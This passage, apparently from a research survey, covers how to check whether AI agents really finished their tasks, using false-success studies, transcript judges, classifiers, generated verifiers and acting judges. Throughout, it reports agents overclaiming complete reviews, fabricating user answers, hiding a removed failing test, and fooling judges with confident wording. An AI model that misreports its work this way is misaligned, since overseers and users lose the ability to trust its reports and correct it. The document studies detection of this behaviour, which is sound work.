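The labels also don't identify which statement was false. Suppose the refund agent issues the $80, forgets to close the complaint and tells the customer that the refund has gone through. The run fails and the message contains a completion phrase, so it counts as a false success even though the message is true. The 616 cases therefore include both false statements about an action's effect and true statements in runs that failed for another reason. The τ²-bench grader also passes some near-misses, and Advani's method counts false claims in those runs as true.

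In telecom, the customer has tools of their own and can check whether the phone works. An agent that knows this may have less opportunity to claim success too early, which could explain the low rate there. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from airline and retail tasks in many other ways. Ambiguous messages don't explain the gap, because even if all of them were false successes, the share in telecom would be only 21%.

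The share of failures that models reported as successes also varied widely, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in the false successes, this reasoning tended to explain why the request should have worked rather than check whether it had.

### Model judges that read only the transcript

If the agent's own report isn't enough, a team might have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 of the τ²-bench runs. Each judge produced a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating for that verdict, which together give each run a suspicion score.

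AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score separates false successes from true ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value below 0.5 means the judge tends to give true successes the higher suspicion scores.

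| Judge | Full transcript | Without the agent's last message | Full transcript and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |

Three other prompts did no better. One gave the judge a checklist, one told it to go through the run turn by turn, and one removed the agent's own text, leaving only the tool calls and results. The third column is the most surprising, because the specification lists the actions that a correct run should contain, and a judge could have compared that list with the agent's calls.

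Advani's explanation is that the judges trust confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge has good reason to be surer of a failure that the agent admits. The second column, which shows results with the last message removed, is a better test. Four of the five judges improved, which supports the explanation, but even the best reached only 0.640. Confident wording is probably part of the problem, and the rest is that these models could not tell from the calls and results that something had gone wrong.

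The AppWorld version of the experiment adds little. The judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, and the best AUROC was 0.537. Advani concludes that the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. But all 200 runs had failed, and the score measured whether judges could tell failures where the agent falsely claimed success from failures it had admitted. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" with full confidence every time and scored 0.5.

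### A word-counting classifier as a monitor

Advani also trained small classifiers on the τ²-bench runs. They count words and pairs of words in the agent's last message and learn which ones are more common in false successes than in true ones. On tasks that were not in the training data, a classifier made of decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83. A simpler linear model and a neural network of 184 million parameters did about as well. The decision trees take about a millisecond per run, while a call to a model judge takes about four seconds.

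Advani compared the methods as monitors by having each flag the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious. The classifier caught 72% of the false successes, and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. At a company with 10,000 completed runs a month and the same error rates, staff would review the 1,000 runs flagged by the classifier, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200.

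The two percentages come from different mixtures of runs, however. For any monitor,

share of false successes found = flag rate × share of flags that are right ÷ share of runs that are false successes

The classifier's figures fit a collection in which 7% of runs are false successes, but the judge's figures, with 58% of its flags correct, fit only one in which about 45% are. In a collection with that many false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. When the judge's results are converted to a collection with 7% false successes, it finds about 16% of them, and about 11% of its flags are correct. The classifier still has a large advantage, but the judge no longer has its apparent lead in the accuracy of its flags (58% against 50%).

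A classifier can also score well for reasons mostly unrelated to detecting false claims. Telecom accounts for 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. Labeling every telecom run safe and every other run suspicious would give an AUROC of about 0.71 on the whole collection, higher than any judge's. This shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the classifier scored 0.834 on the sample used for the judges, which Advani balanced across domains.

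The overlap between labels and features is harder to dismiss. Word patterns determined which failed runs counted as false successes, and the classifier then used words from the same messages. When Advani removed the classifier's 30 most important words, its AUROC hardly changed. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, nearly as high as training on the last message alone. But these scores are well above 0.83, so they seem to come from tests where the same tasks appeared in the training data, and where a classifier can do well by learning which tasks agents often fail.

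The classifier's score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the linear model recovered to 0.83. A shop would need to check a few hundred of its own runs against the ledger before it could use the method. Since it has to build the ledger query anyway, it could find nonexistent refunds more directly by running that query on every claimed refund. The classifier is more useful for promises that no table records.

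### Newer detectors and real coding sessions

The strongest judge in Advani's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) presents a detector that compares a coding agent's report with the session it describes. On reports from ordinary use, the detector's macro-F1 was about 13 percentage points higher than the baseline's. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports.

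F1 and AUROC are different measures, so this lead is not directly comparable with Advani's results. The difference in tasks probably matters more. When a coding agent writes that all tests pass, a reader can check whether the session contains a test run and its output. When a service agent writes that a return is complete, all its calls may have succeeded even though the shop's policy required an exchange. Detecting that error requires knowing what the agent should have done. Transcripts may therefore be good evidence of whether a report matches the agent's actions, but weaker evidence of whether the task succeeded.

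False reports also take up developers' time. In conversations where the agent later admitted one, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes. Overstated success was the most common type of false report.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organization Transluce, used a newer judge, Claude Opus 5, to search 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling. The judge's instructions define overselling as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session shows. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every case the first had rated severe. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents.

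That figure covers only severe cases, such as unchecked code that went live or invented test results, and is probably too low even for those. The researchers refined the instructions mostly to avoid false alarms, and claims that misled by omission were hard to detect because the judge had to search the entire transcript for something missing. The study reports rates of overselling but not the judge's error rate, so it doesn't show how much better a newer judge is than the ones Advani tested.

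### Claims about work that leaves the environment unchanged

Some tasks consist mostly of reading. If the shop asks an agent to review 60 complaints for signs of a dangerous lamp, an agent that reads all of them can leave the same records as one that reads ten. Only the execution history shows the difference.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Each of the benchmark's five tasks asks an agent to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check mathematical proofs. All the files fit into the models' context windows, and nothing stops the agent from reading them. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if the tool results contained at least one line that occurs only in that file. This measure is lenient, since in 18%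 of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the coverage claims in each report. The program gave the judge the list of untouched files, so the judge only had to decide what the agent had claimed, a much easier task than Advani's judges had. The files also contained planted defects, such as a flaw that a reader can find only by connecting two files.

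| What happened in the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| It skipped files and said so | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

In 80% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent misled, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5 misled, it always claimed a complete review, while Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap.

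Runs with a false claim missed defects 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. Part of this may reflect the mixture of tasks, because some had both harder defects and more skipped files. Still, skipping files clearly leads to missed defects, because agents reported a defect 83% of the time when the relevant lines had appeared in the tool results and almost never otherwise. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but readers of their reports know that someone still has to check those files.

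In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work. Requiring subagents increased the share of runs that touched every file. But among the runs that remained incomplete, 83% to 100% were still misleading, depending on the model. With subagents, the main agent reports on reading it delegated, so its report can repeat a subagent's false claim.

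The rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files larger because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and an agent would probably read every file if there were only three. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model. Still, they tested current models in the software that developers normally use them with. Their prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and they even asked the agents to explain how they had chosen what to review.

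### Error, fabrication and intent

Suppose the refund agent writes that the $80 is on its way, but no such refund exists. If the payment tool returned success and the bank rejected the payment an hour later, the agent passed on a response that turned out to be wrong. If the agent refunded the desk order by mistake, it misread the records. If the tool returned an error and the agent reported success anyway, its message contradicts the error it received. All three are false successes as Advani defines them, because the claim doesn't match the environment. Only the third would count as overclaiming for Smyth and colleagues, who compare the claim with the agent's own record. Both definitions deliberately leave out intent.

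An agent can make a baseless claim without being dishonest. In VIGIL, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues say the agent may have misjudged the situation or used "success" as a way to end the task, and that they cannot tell which from their data. One model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, got no credit on any of the tasks that required reporting an object's state. It answered "success" or "fail" where the benchmark required "on", "off", "open" or "closed", which is evidence of a formatting problem rather than dishonesty.

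The sessions in the Transluce study offer better evidence because they often include the agent's reasoning. In one, an agent had to ask the user 16 questions about a planned product, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned an empty answer each time. In its reasoning, the agent still attributed a specific choice to the user after each question, and it saved these choices in a file for other agents to follow. The agent fabricated the answers, since there was nothing it could have misread, but its reasoning does not show that it knew they were invented.

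In another session, the agent was converting a set of tests and noted in its reasoning that it had removed one that was failing. It then marked the conversion as complete in its summary without mentioning the removal. Because the agent had the correct information and left it out, this is stronger evidence of concealment than a mismatch between report and environment, though careless summarizing could produce the same text. Transluce's instructions treat invented results as severe whether or not the session shows what the agent believed, so the 1.8% is not a rate of deliberate deception.

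Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may produce false reports without any plan to deceive. If the people or programs that score an agent's work see mainly its final message, an agent that admits a gap can score lower than one that claims to have finished. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

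OpenAI's remedy was to train the model on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The training may still have had an effect, because Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 on the same reviews. The situations also differ, since admitting failure is the only honest way to finish an impossible task, whereas an agent that has skipped half the files in a review could also go back and read them.

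## Verifiers that are given more evidence

A judge that reads only the transcript cannot tell whether the $80 refund exists. A query to the payment ledger can show that, but someone still has to decide which records to look up and what they should contain. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on where testers can get one.

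### How a tester knows the right result

The survey covers four possibilities:

| Oracle | Where the right result comes from | Example for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| specified | a formal specification, or assertions in the code | refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid |
| derived | earlier versions, documentation, or relations between runs | staff refunded $80 for the same damage last month |
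| implicit | faults that are errors in almost any program | the refund tool crashed halfway |
| human | a person who examines the result | a supervisor reads the complaint and looks at the photo |

An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the shop, but it misses a refund on the desk order because nothing crashes. A human can catch that mistake, but checking takes effort and humans make errors too. In a study cited by Barr and colleagues, people sorted rules that a tool had inferred from the behavior of Java programs, and they misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

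An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it gives no false passes. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so it gives no false fails. Test oracles cannot in general be both, and most of the verifiers below give up some completeness.

### A check that needs no right answer

A metamorphic relation is a derived oracle that compares several runs. The tester changes the input in a way that should either change the output predictably or leave it the same, then checks whether the output matches that expectation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu.

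Suppose an airline customer has bookings to Oslo and Rome and asks an agent to cancel the Oslo flight. The refund depends on fares, fees and membership, and the tester has not worked it out. But it should not depend on which booking the database lists first. Let *x* be the database with Oslo first, *x*′ the same database with Rome first, and *R* the refund that exists after the run. The tester resets the environment, runs the agent on each version and requires

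*R*(*x*) = *R*(*x*′)

If the agent refunds $210 in one run and $340 in the other, at least one amount is wrong, perhaps because the agent cancels whichever booking comes first. If it refunds $210 both times, the relation holds, but the agent may have left out the same fee both times. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the relation, because it refunds $0 in both runs. The tester therefore also needs at least one ordinary assertion, for example that the Oslo booking is cancelled and the Rome booking is not.

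Agents also vary from run to run. If an agent gets the refund right in 90% of runs and makes the same mistake in the rest, the two amounts will differ in 18% of pairs even if the order has no influence. Each of these pairs contains a wrong run, but to tell whether the order affects the result, the tester has to repeat both versions and compare the error rates. Barr and colleagues describe statistical tests of this kind for programs whose output varies.

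The relation must also fit the request. If the customer writes "cancel my first booking", the order may legitimately matter. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) manually reviewed 937 violations and found that many were not real faults. Still, one relation works for any number of customers, without anyone calculating their refunds. Dip and colleagues used the same principle when they required the counts from two filtered searches to add up to the unfiltered count.

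### How Veritas writes a verifier

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to write verifiers for tasks that have none. It is a coding agent with extra instructions and reference material. It receives the task statement and the initial environment, but no reference solution, official tests or example runs. It uses these to write a program that will judge every attempt at the task. On τ²-bench, the task statement includes the author's note on what the task is meant to test, which ordinary customer complaints to a shop don't include.

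One of the three things Veritas adds to the coding agent is a list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it judges a run. For τ²-bench, the list contains the conversation and the database before and after the run. For the command-line benchmarks, it contains only the files that the agent left behind. The verifier may not rely on anything else, and it must leave a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether the agent met it. In τ²-bench, the verifier may use the conversation only for requirements that it cannot settle by comparing the database before and after the run.

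The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated. Most concern finance and law, with 698 on banking operations and 77 on airlines. The coding agent searches the library and uses only the rules that apply to the task. In one τ²-bench task, a silver member books a basic-economy flight and wants all her free bags. Without the library, the coding agent Claude Code looked at existing basic-economy bookings, found none with a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. It rejected the correct booking, which had one bag. With the library, Claude Code found a rule from another task that gives silver members two free bags in ordinary economy, guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, and accepted the booking. The guess was right, but it depended on the library already containing rules from the same airline.

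The rest consists of nine principles for the coding agent to follow when writing the verifier. The verifier should judge outcomes rather than how the agent being tested reached them, and it should fail a run that does nothing or only claims success. Each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating correct from wrong work. If the finished verifier crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

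A banking task shows why it matters whether state or conversation takes precedence. A customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. In a correct run, the agent verifies her identity, checks her transactions, and then tells her that she qualifies. The database then also contains her application for another card. Zhang and colleagues removed the call that logs the identity verification, along with its result, from such a run. The rest of the conversation stayed the same, but the database no longer recorded a verification, so the official grader failed the run.

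A verifier written by OpenCode, the same coding agent without the additions, passed the run. This verifier accepted either a new verification record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave them, and the customer's date of birth was still in the conversation. The verifier from Veritas accepted only the record and failed the run.

The plain verifier's verdict had some basis, since the agent had asked the right questions. But a customer who gives a date of birth has not shown that it matches the bank's file. The rule that state comes first depends on accurate records. In an environment like MedAgentBench, which acknowledges writes without storing them, the rule would fail every agent that sent the correct writes.

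Sometimes a verifier can create a case with a known answer. One scientific task is to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The task includes only signals from an undamaged plate, so plain OpenCode checked that the program returned a point on the plate. A placeholder program that always returned the center passed this check. Veritas altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points and required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed this test and the reference solution passed.

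### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compare the generated verifiers with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the two verdicts agree. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is the share expected if both verifiers kept their pass rates but chose which runs to pass at random. If the official grader and a generated verifier each pass 30 of 100 runs and agree on 90, then *p*ₑ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and *κ* = 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. A verifier that fails every run would agree with the official grader on 70 of the 100, but its kappa would be 0.

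All the results below use the same model, GLM-5.2. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong. The middle column gives the best result among seven coding agents without the additions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best plain coding agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

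Veritas's lead of 0.06 on τ²-bench is weak evidence that it is better than the best alternative. Two runs of plain Claude Code on that benchmark differed by more than that (0.08), and Zhang and colleagues had designed Veritas on the same tasks. The two command-line benchmarks are a fairer test because Zhang and colleagues added them after fixing the design, though they have few tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where both could be scored.

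There is stronger evidence that the setup around the model matters. On τ²-bench, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across the seven plain coding agents, which all used the same model. More information did not help by itself. When the coding agent had the evidence list and the rule library but not the authoring principles, kappa fell to 0.25, compared with 0.56 for plain OpenCode, because the agent added checks that rejected correct work.

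That is also the main weakness of the full system. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, compared with 30% to 42% for the plain coding agents. But the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing and 89% of the damaged ones. If these rates held for an agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs, the verifiers would accept only about 31% of runs, and nearly half of the runs they rejected would be correct. About 86% of the runs they accepted would be correct, so an acceptance is much more informative than a rejection.

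The constructed runs may still make the verifiers look more accurate than they are. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to predict which positions in six proteins carry an unnamed feature. Verifiers from two other coding agents relied on wrong guesses at the answer and rejected the reference solution. The one from Veritas checked only that each predicted position held the right kind of amino acid, and it agreed with the official grader on all seven test runs. But none of the wrong runs produced a well-formed prediction. The Veritas verifier would have passed an agent that listed the wrong positions, as long as they held the right kind of amino acid.

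### Judges that act before they judge

Veritas has to decide what to check before any run exists. A judge that works after the run can follow up what it finds. *SCOUT* describes such a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It gives one verdict on whether the task is complete and another on whether the agent did anything unsafe, such as exposing private data. It works as follows:

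1. A model receives the instruction, the initial screenshot and the list of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, because the agent's claims about its own success may be false.
2. Without access to any tools, the model writes one checklist for completion and one for safety, both specific to the task.
3. A probing agent takes the checklists into the environment as the run left it. It can run commands and Python code, click through applications and retrieve screenshots from the run.
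4. After at most 20 turns, it returns both verdicts and explains them with the evidence it found.

In one case, an agent had changed file permissions. The screenshots didn't show which files the command had affected, but SCOUT inspected the files and found that everyone could now read hidden databases of passwords and other credentials. In another case, the task was only to add recipients to an email, and SCOUT found a "Sending" message on the screen.

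The table compares judges on AutoElicit-Bench, a safety benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the model behind each. The scores are F1, in percent.

| Judge | What it can examine | Completion F1 | Unsafe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | the last screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| ZeroGUI | all screenshots | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| VAGEN | the final environment | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| IRA | the final environment | 68.6 | 38.9 |
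| SCOUT | the final environment, with separate checklists | 74.5 | 75.4 |

Access to the environment improved the verdicts on completion. On safety, VAGEN and IRA did worse than ZeroGUI, which only reads. VAGEN and IRA were designed to verify completion. They received the same general safety criteria as SCOUT but often didn't identify what could have gone wrong in the particular task. On OS-Blind, another safety benchmark, SCOUT judged 76.4% of runs correctly, ZeroGUI 70.0% and IRA 43.6%.

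Writing the checklists in a separate step accounts for much of SCOUT's lead. When the same model wrote its checklists and investigated within a single prompt, its unsafe F1 fell from 75.4 to 53.1, and it spent about 200 tokens reasoning about the checklist instead of 1,600. Just offering the model a dummy tool during the separate step cut its reasoning by a third. The study suggests that models have learned to call tools instead of thinking, a habit that is usually enough to complete a task but not to foresee its risks.

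Some of the difference between the judges that act and those that only read may come from the runs they examined. The judges that act need a live environment, so each examined its own new set of runs, while the others shared one fixed set. The safety labels on AutoElicit-Bench also come from the benchmark's own evaluator, so unsafe F1 measures agreement with another verifier, which may be wrong.

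*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced IRA, reports a better-controlled comparison between verifiers that act and verifiers that only read what they are given. The researchers replayed 321 recorded runs in ten categories of desktop software. GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% of the runs correctly when given only the initial and final screenshots, and 86.9% when used as part of IRA, which lists the conditions for completion and then checks each one with tools. In one run, the agent had updated a spreadsheet with a command, but the window still showed the old values. The model with only the screenshots judged the run a failure, while IRA opened the file and judged it a success.

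IRA still gave 34 false fails and only 8 false passes. DistRL, the strongest of the published judges that only read, gave 59 false fails and 9 false passes. Acting therefore helped mainly by confirming correct work that a screenshot could not confirm. With a weaker model, acting can have the opposite effect. When Qwen3.6 could explore only by clicking, it wrongly failed more runs than it did from screenshots alone, probably because it treated a run as failed when it couldn't find evidence of success. With the full set of tools, it reached 85.0%.

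A judge that acts can also change what it is judging. Shi and colleagues ran the official grading script after each inspection, and it counted 152 successes after IRA with GPT-5.5 but 171 for the judges that only read. Replays are never perfectly identical, so the judge may not have caused all of the difference. But 19 runs out of 321 is enough to matter, and a judge that clicks through a payment screen could do real damage. It is safer to let the judge inspect a copy of the environment, or to give it read-only access where no copy is possible, as with a bank.

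Token use is less of an obstacle than it seems. IRA with GPT-5.5 used about 15,000 tokens on a typical run, five times as many as the judge with two screenshots. A few long investigations raised IRA's average to 60,000. ZeroGUI used 2.8 times as many tokens as SCOUT because it reads every screenshot, while SCOUT retrieves only those it needs.

### What a verifier can sense

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) isolates the effect of the evidence by giving similar detectors different sensors. In a simulation, a two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed. The robot judged its own success from its joint data, and for each task Bedi kept 500 attempts that the robot had marked as successes. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg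 insertions had actually failed.

One detector received statistics on the speed of the arms' joints, and the other received the object's position and visible size in the final camera image. The table shows how many of the false successes each detector found in a test set of 150 attempts per task.

| Task | From joint data | From the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

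A failed transfer changes the load on the arm, so the joints move differently. A peg that stops just outside its socket affects the joint data much less, but the camera shows where the peg is. The joint-data detector also rejected 19% of the successful insertions, compared with 1% for the camera.

The figures for joint data are probably too high. The detector relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise would hide on a real robot, but the simulation had no such noise. The robot's controller also knew the peg's true position and adjusted its movements to it, which left clues in the joint data that another controller might not leave. The experiment covered only two tasks and one random seed, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. An agent's tool responses are limited in a similar way to joint data. They show when a refund call went visibly wrong,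 but they contain little evidence of a refund that went smoothly to the wrong order.

### Reading the full log

The final state of the environment can't show how the agent reached it, or why the agent failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also examine the complete log, which records everything the agent received, did and submitted, and how the grader scored it. Logs have revealed coding agents that passed by finding the fix in the project's later history, and a scoring bug that understated one model's result by 16%.

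Their own case study covers 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse than weaker ones. They gave two model judges the full log and the expected answer, but not the grade, and had them assess whether the run should have passed. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

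When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents consistently passed, on average, only about 1.6% of the 25 faulty tasks. Low pass rates were one reason the researchers suspected these tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the score. The manual review justifies the removal, but the increase does not measure how many correct runs the grader had rejected.

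On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to check how often agents gave in, which the score doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for consistent success, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

One objection is that the logs are too long for people to read, so a model has to judge them and someone has to check the model's judgments. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a log is far easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible for a question such as whether the agent granted an upgrade, but less convincing for whether the whole task succeeded, on which Advani's transcript judges did little better than guessing. More usefully, Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing down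 exactly what counts as the behavior, giving the judge everything the agent was told, and comparing the judge's labels with human ones on logs that were not used to refine the judge's instructions.

### Who checks the verifier

A verifier can be tested on a limited number of runs whose outcomes someone has established in another way, so checking it does not require an endless series of verifiers. Shi and colleagues had people label runs on 100 automatically generated tasks, and IRA matched the human labels on 94, a kappa of 0.84. Agreement with an existing grader is weaker evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a generated verifier that correctly fails a run is counted as wrong if the official grader is too lenient.

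The errors matter more when a developer uses the verdicts to train an agent or to choose between versions of it. For example, a verifier might pass 95% of correct runs. Version A of the refund agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and the verifier passes 10% of its failures. Version B succeeds in only 55%, but it often writes a convincing approval note, so the verifier passes 30% of its failures.

| | Version A | Version B |
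|---|---|---|
| true success rate | 60% | 55% |
| correct runs passed, share of all runs | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| wrong runs passed, share of all runs | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| measured pass rate | 61.0% | 65.8% |

A developer who chooses between the agents by score will keep the worse one, and the next version will start with the same habit. More test runs would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

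Errors that the agent cannot exploit may do much less harm. Shi and colleagues trained an agent on the tasks of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, once with the official scripts as the reward and once with IRA. The agent's final success rate was 34.9% with the scripts and 34.0% with IRA, although the version of IRA used for training had misjudged 15% of runs in the earlier test. Training on generated tasks, which have no scripts, gave 33.5%. These results are encouraging for developers without graders, but they come from one experiment with one training method. A stronger agent, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

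False fails can also distort training. A verifier that rejects correct solutions at random mostly slows the agent's learning. If it instead rejects every correct solution that differs from the one its author had in mind, the agent learns to produce the author's kind of solution, and developers may discard a better version of the agent. Veritas's low acceptance rate for reference solutions could cause either problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that an improvement loop will optimize for a verifier's flaws, but they have not yet tested their generated verifiers in one.

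They did use such a loop to improve Veritas. In each of 32 rounds, they or a model proposed a change, which they kept if agreement with the official verdicts improved on a separate set of tasks. Two of the four changes they kept became authoring principles, accepted under an early rule that required no test of statistical significance. In the last seven rounds, a change had to pass such a test and then a confirmation run, and none passed both. The two principles may still be useful, but the loop is weak evidence that they are, because the improvements could have been noise.

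A robot that learns by imitation can be trained on attempts that it wrongly reported as successful. In Bedi's peg task, nearly a third of the attempts that the robot marked as successful were failures, so training on all of those attempts would have given a robot many failed insertions to imitate. Bedi had provoked those failures, and the rate in ordinary data may be much lower. For both the robot and the refund agent, the developer should check a sample of passed runs before training against evidence that the original verifier did not use, such as the payment ledger for refunds. The developer should repeat this check as training continues, because training removes only the errors that the verifier catches.

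## Judging by human acceptance and later results

People who evaluate public programmes distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is what a programme delivered, and an outcome is what changed for the people it was meant to help. If a job-training scheme teaches 200 people, their certificates are outputs and the jobs they find afterwards are outcomes. Some trainees would have found work anyway, so evaluators also try to estimate how many of the jobs the scheme caused.

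In programme evaluation, a support agent that marks a complaint as closed has produced an output. The outcome is that the customer has the $80 refund or a working lamp and doesn't need to write again. Developers who test agents often use "outcome" to mean the final state of the environment, such as a refund record, which programme evaluators would call an output.

Acceptance by a client falls between the two. A client who accepts a piece of work has judged its quality but doesn't yet know what good it will do.

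### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The benchmark has 240 projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200.

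Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three ratings:

1. A reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same, and its overall quality is higher.

Three people rate each deliverable independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

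The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. Nearly all the work was bad, so they could have agreed that often by chance. Two people who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. But if three people did this, a majority would accept only about 0.3% of deliverables. Majorities actually accepted between 0.8% and 2.5%, so the evaluators did tend to accept the same ones.

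The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

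Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A deliverable could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| poor quality | 45.6% | childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| incomplete | 35.7% | a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | an empty file |
| inconsistencies | 14.8% | a house that looks different in each 3D view |

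A program could catch the empty file and the short video, but it would have much more trouble detecting poor quality, which is the most common fault and the main reason to pay for human evaluators.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with a model judge that opened the files in real applications. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until the judge's acceptance rate matched the evaluators' combined 3.3%. On newer models, the judge then accepted far too much:

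| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
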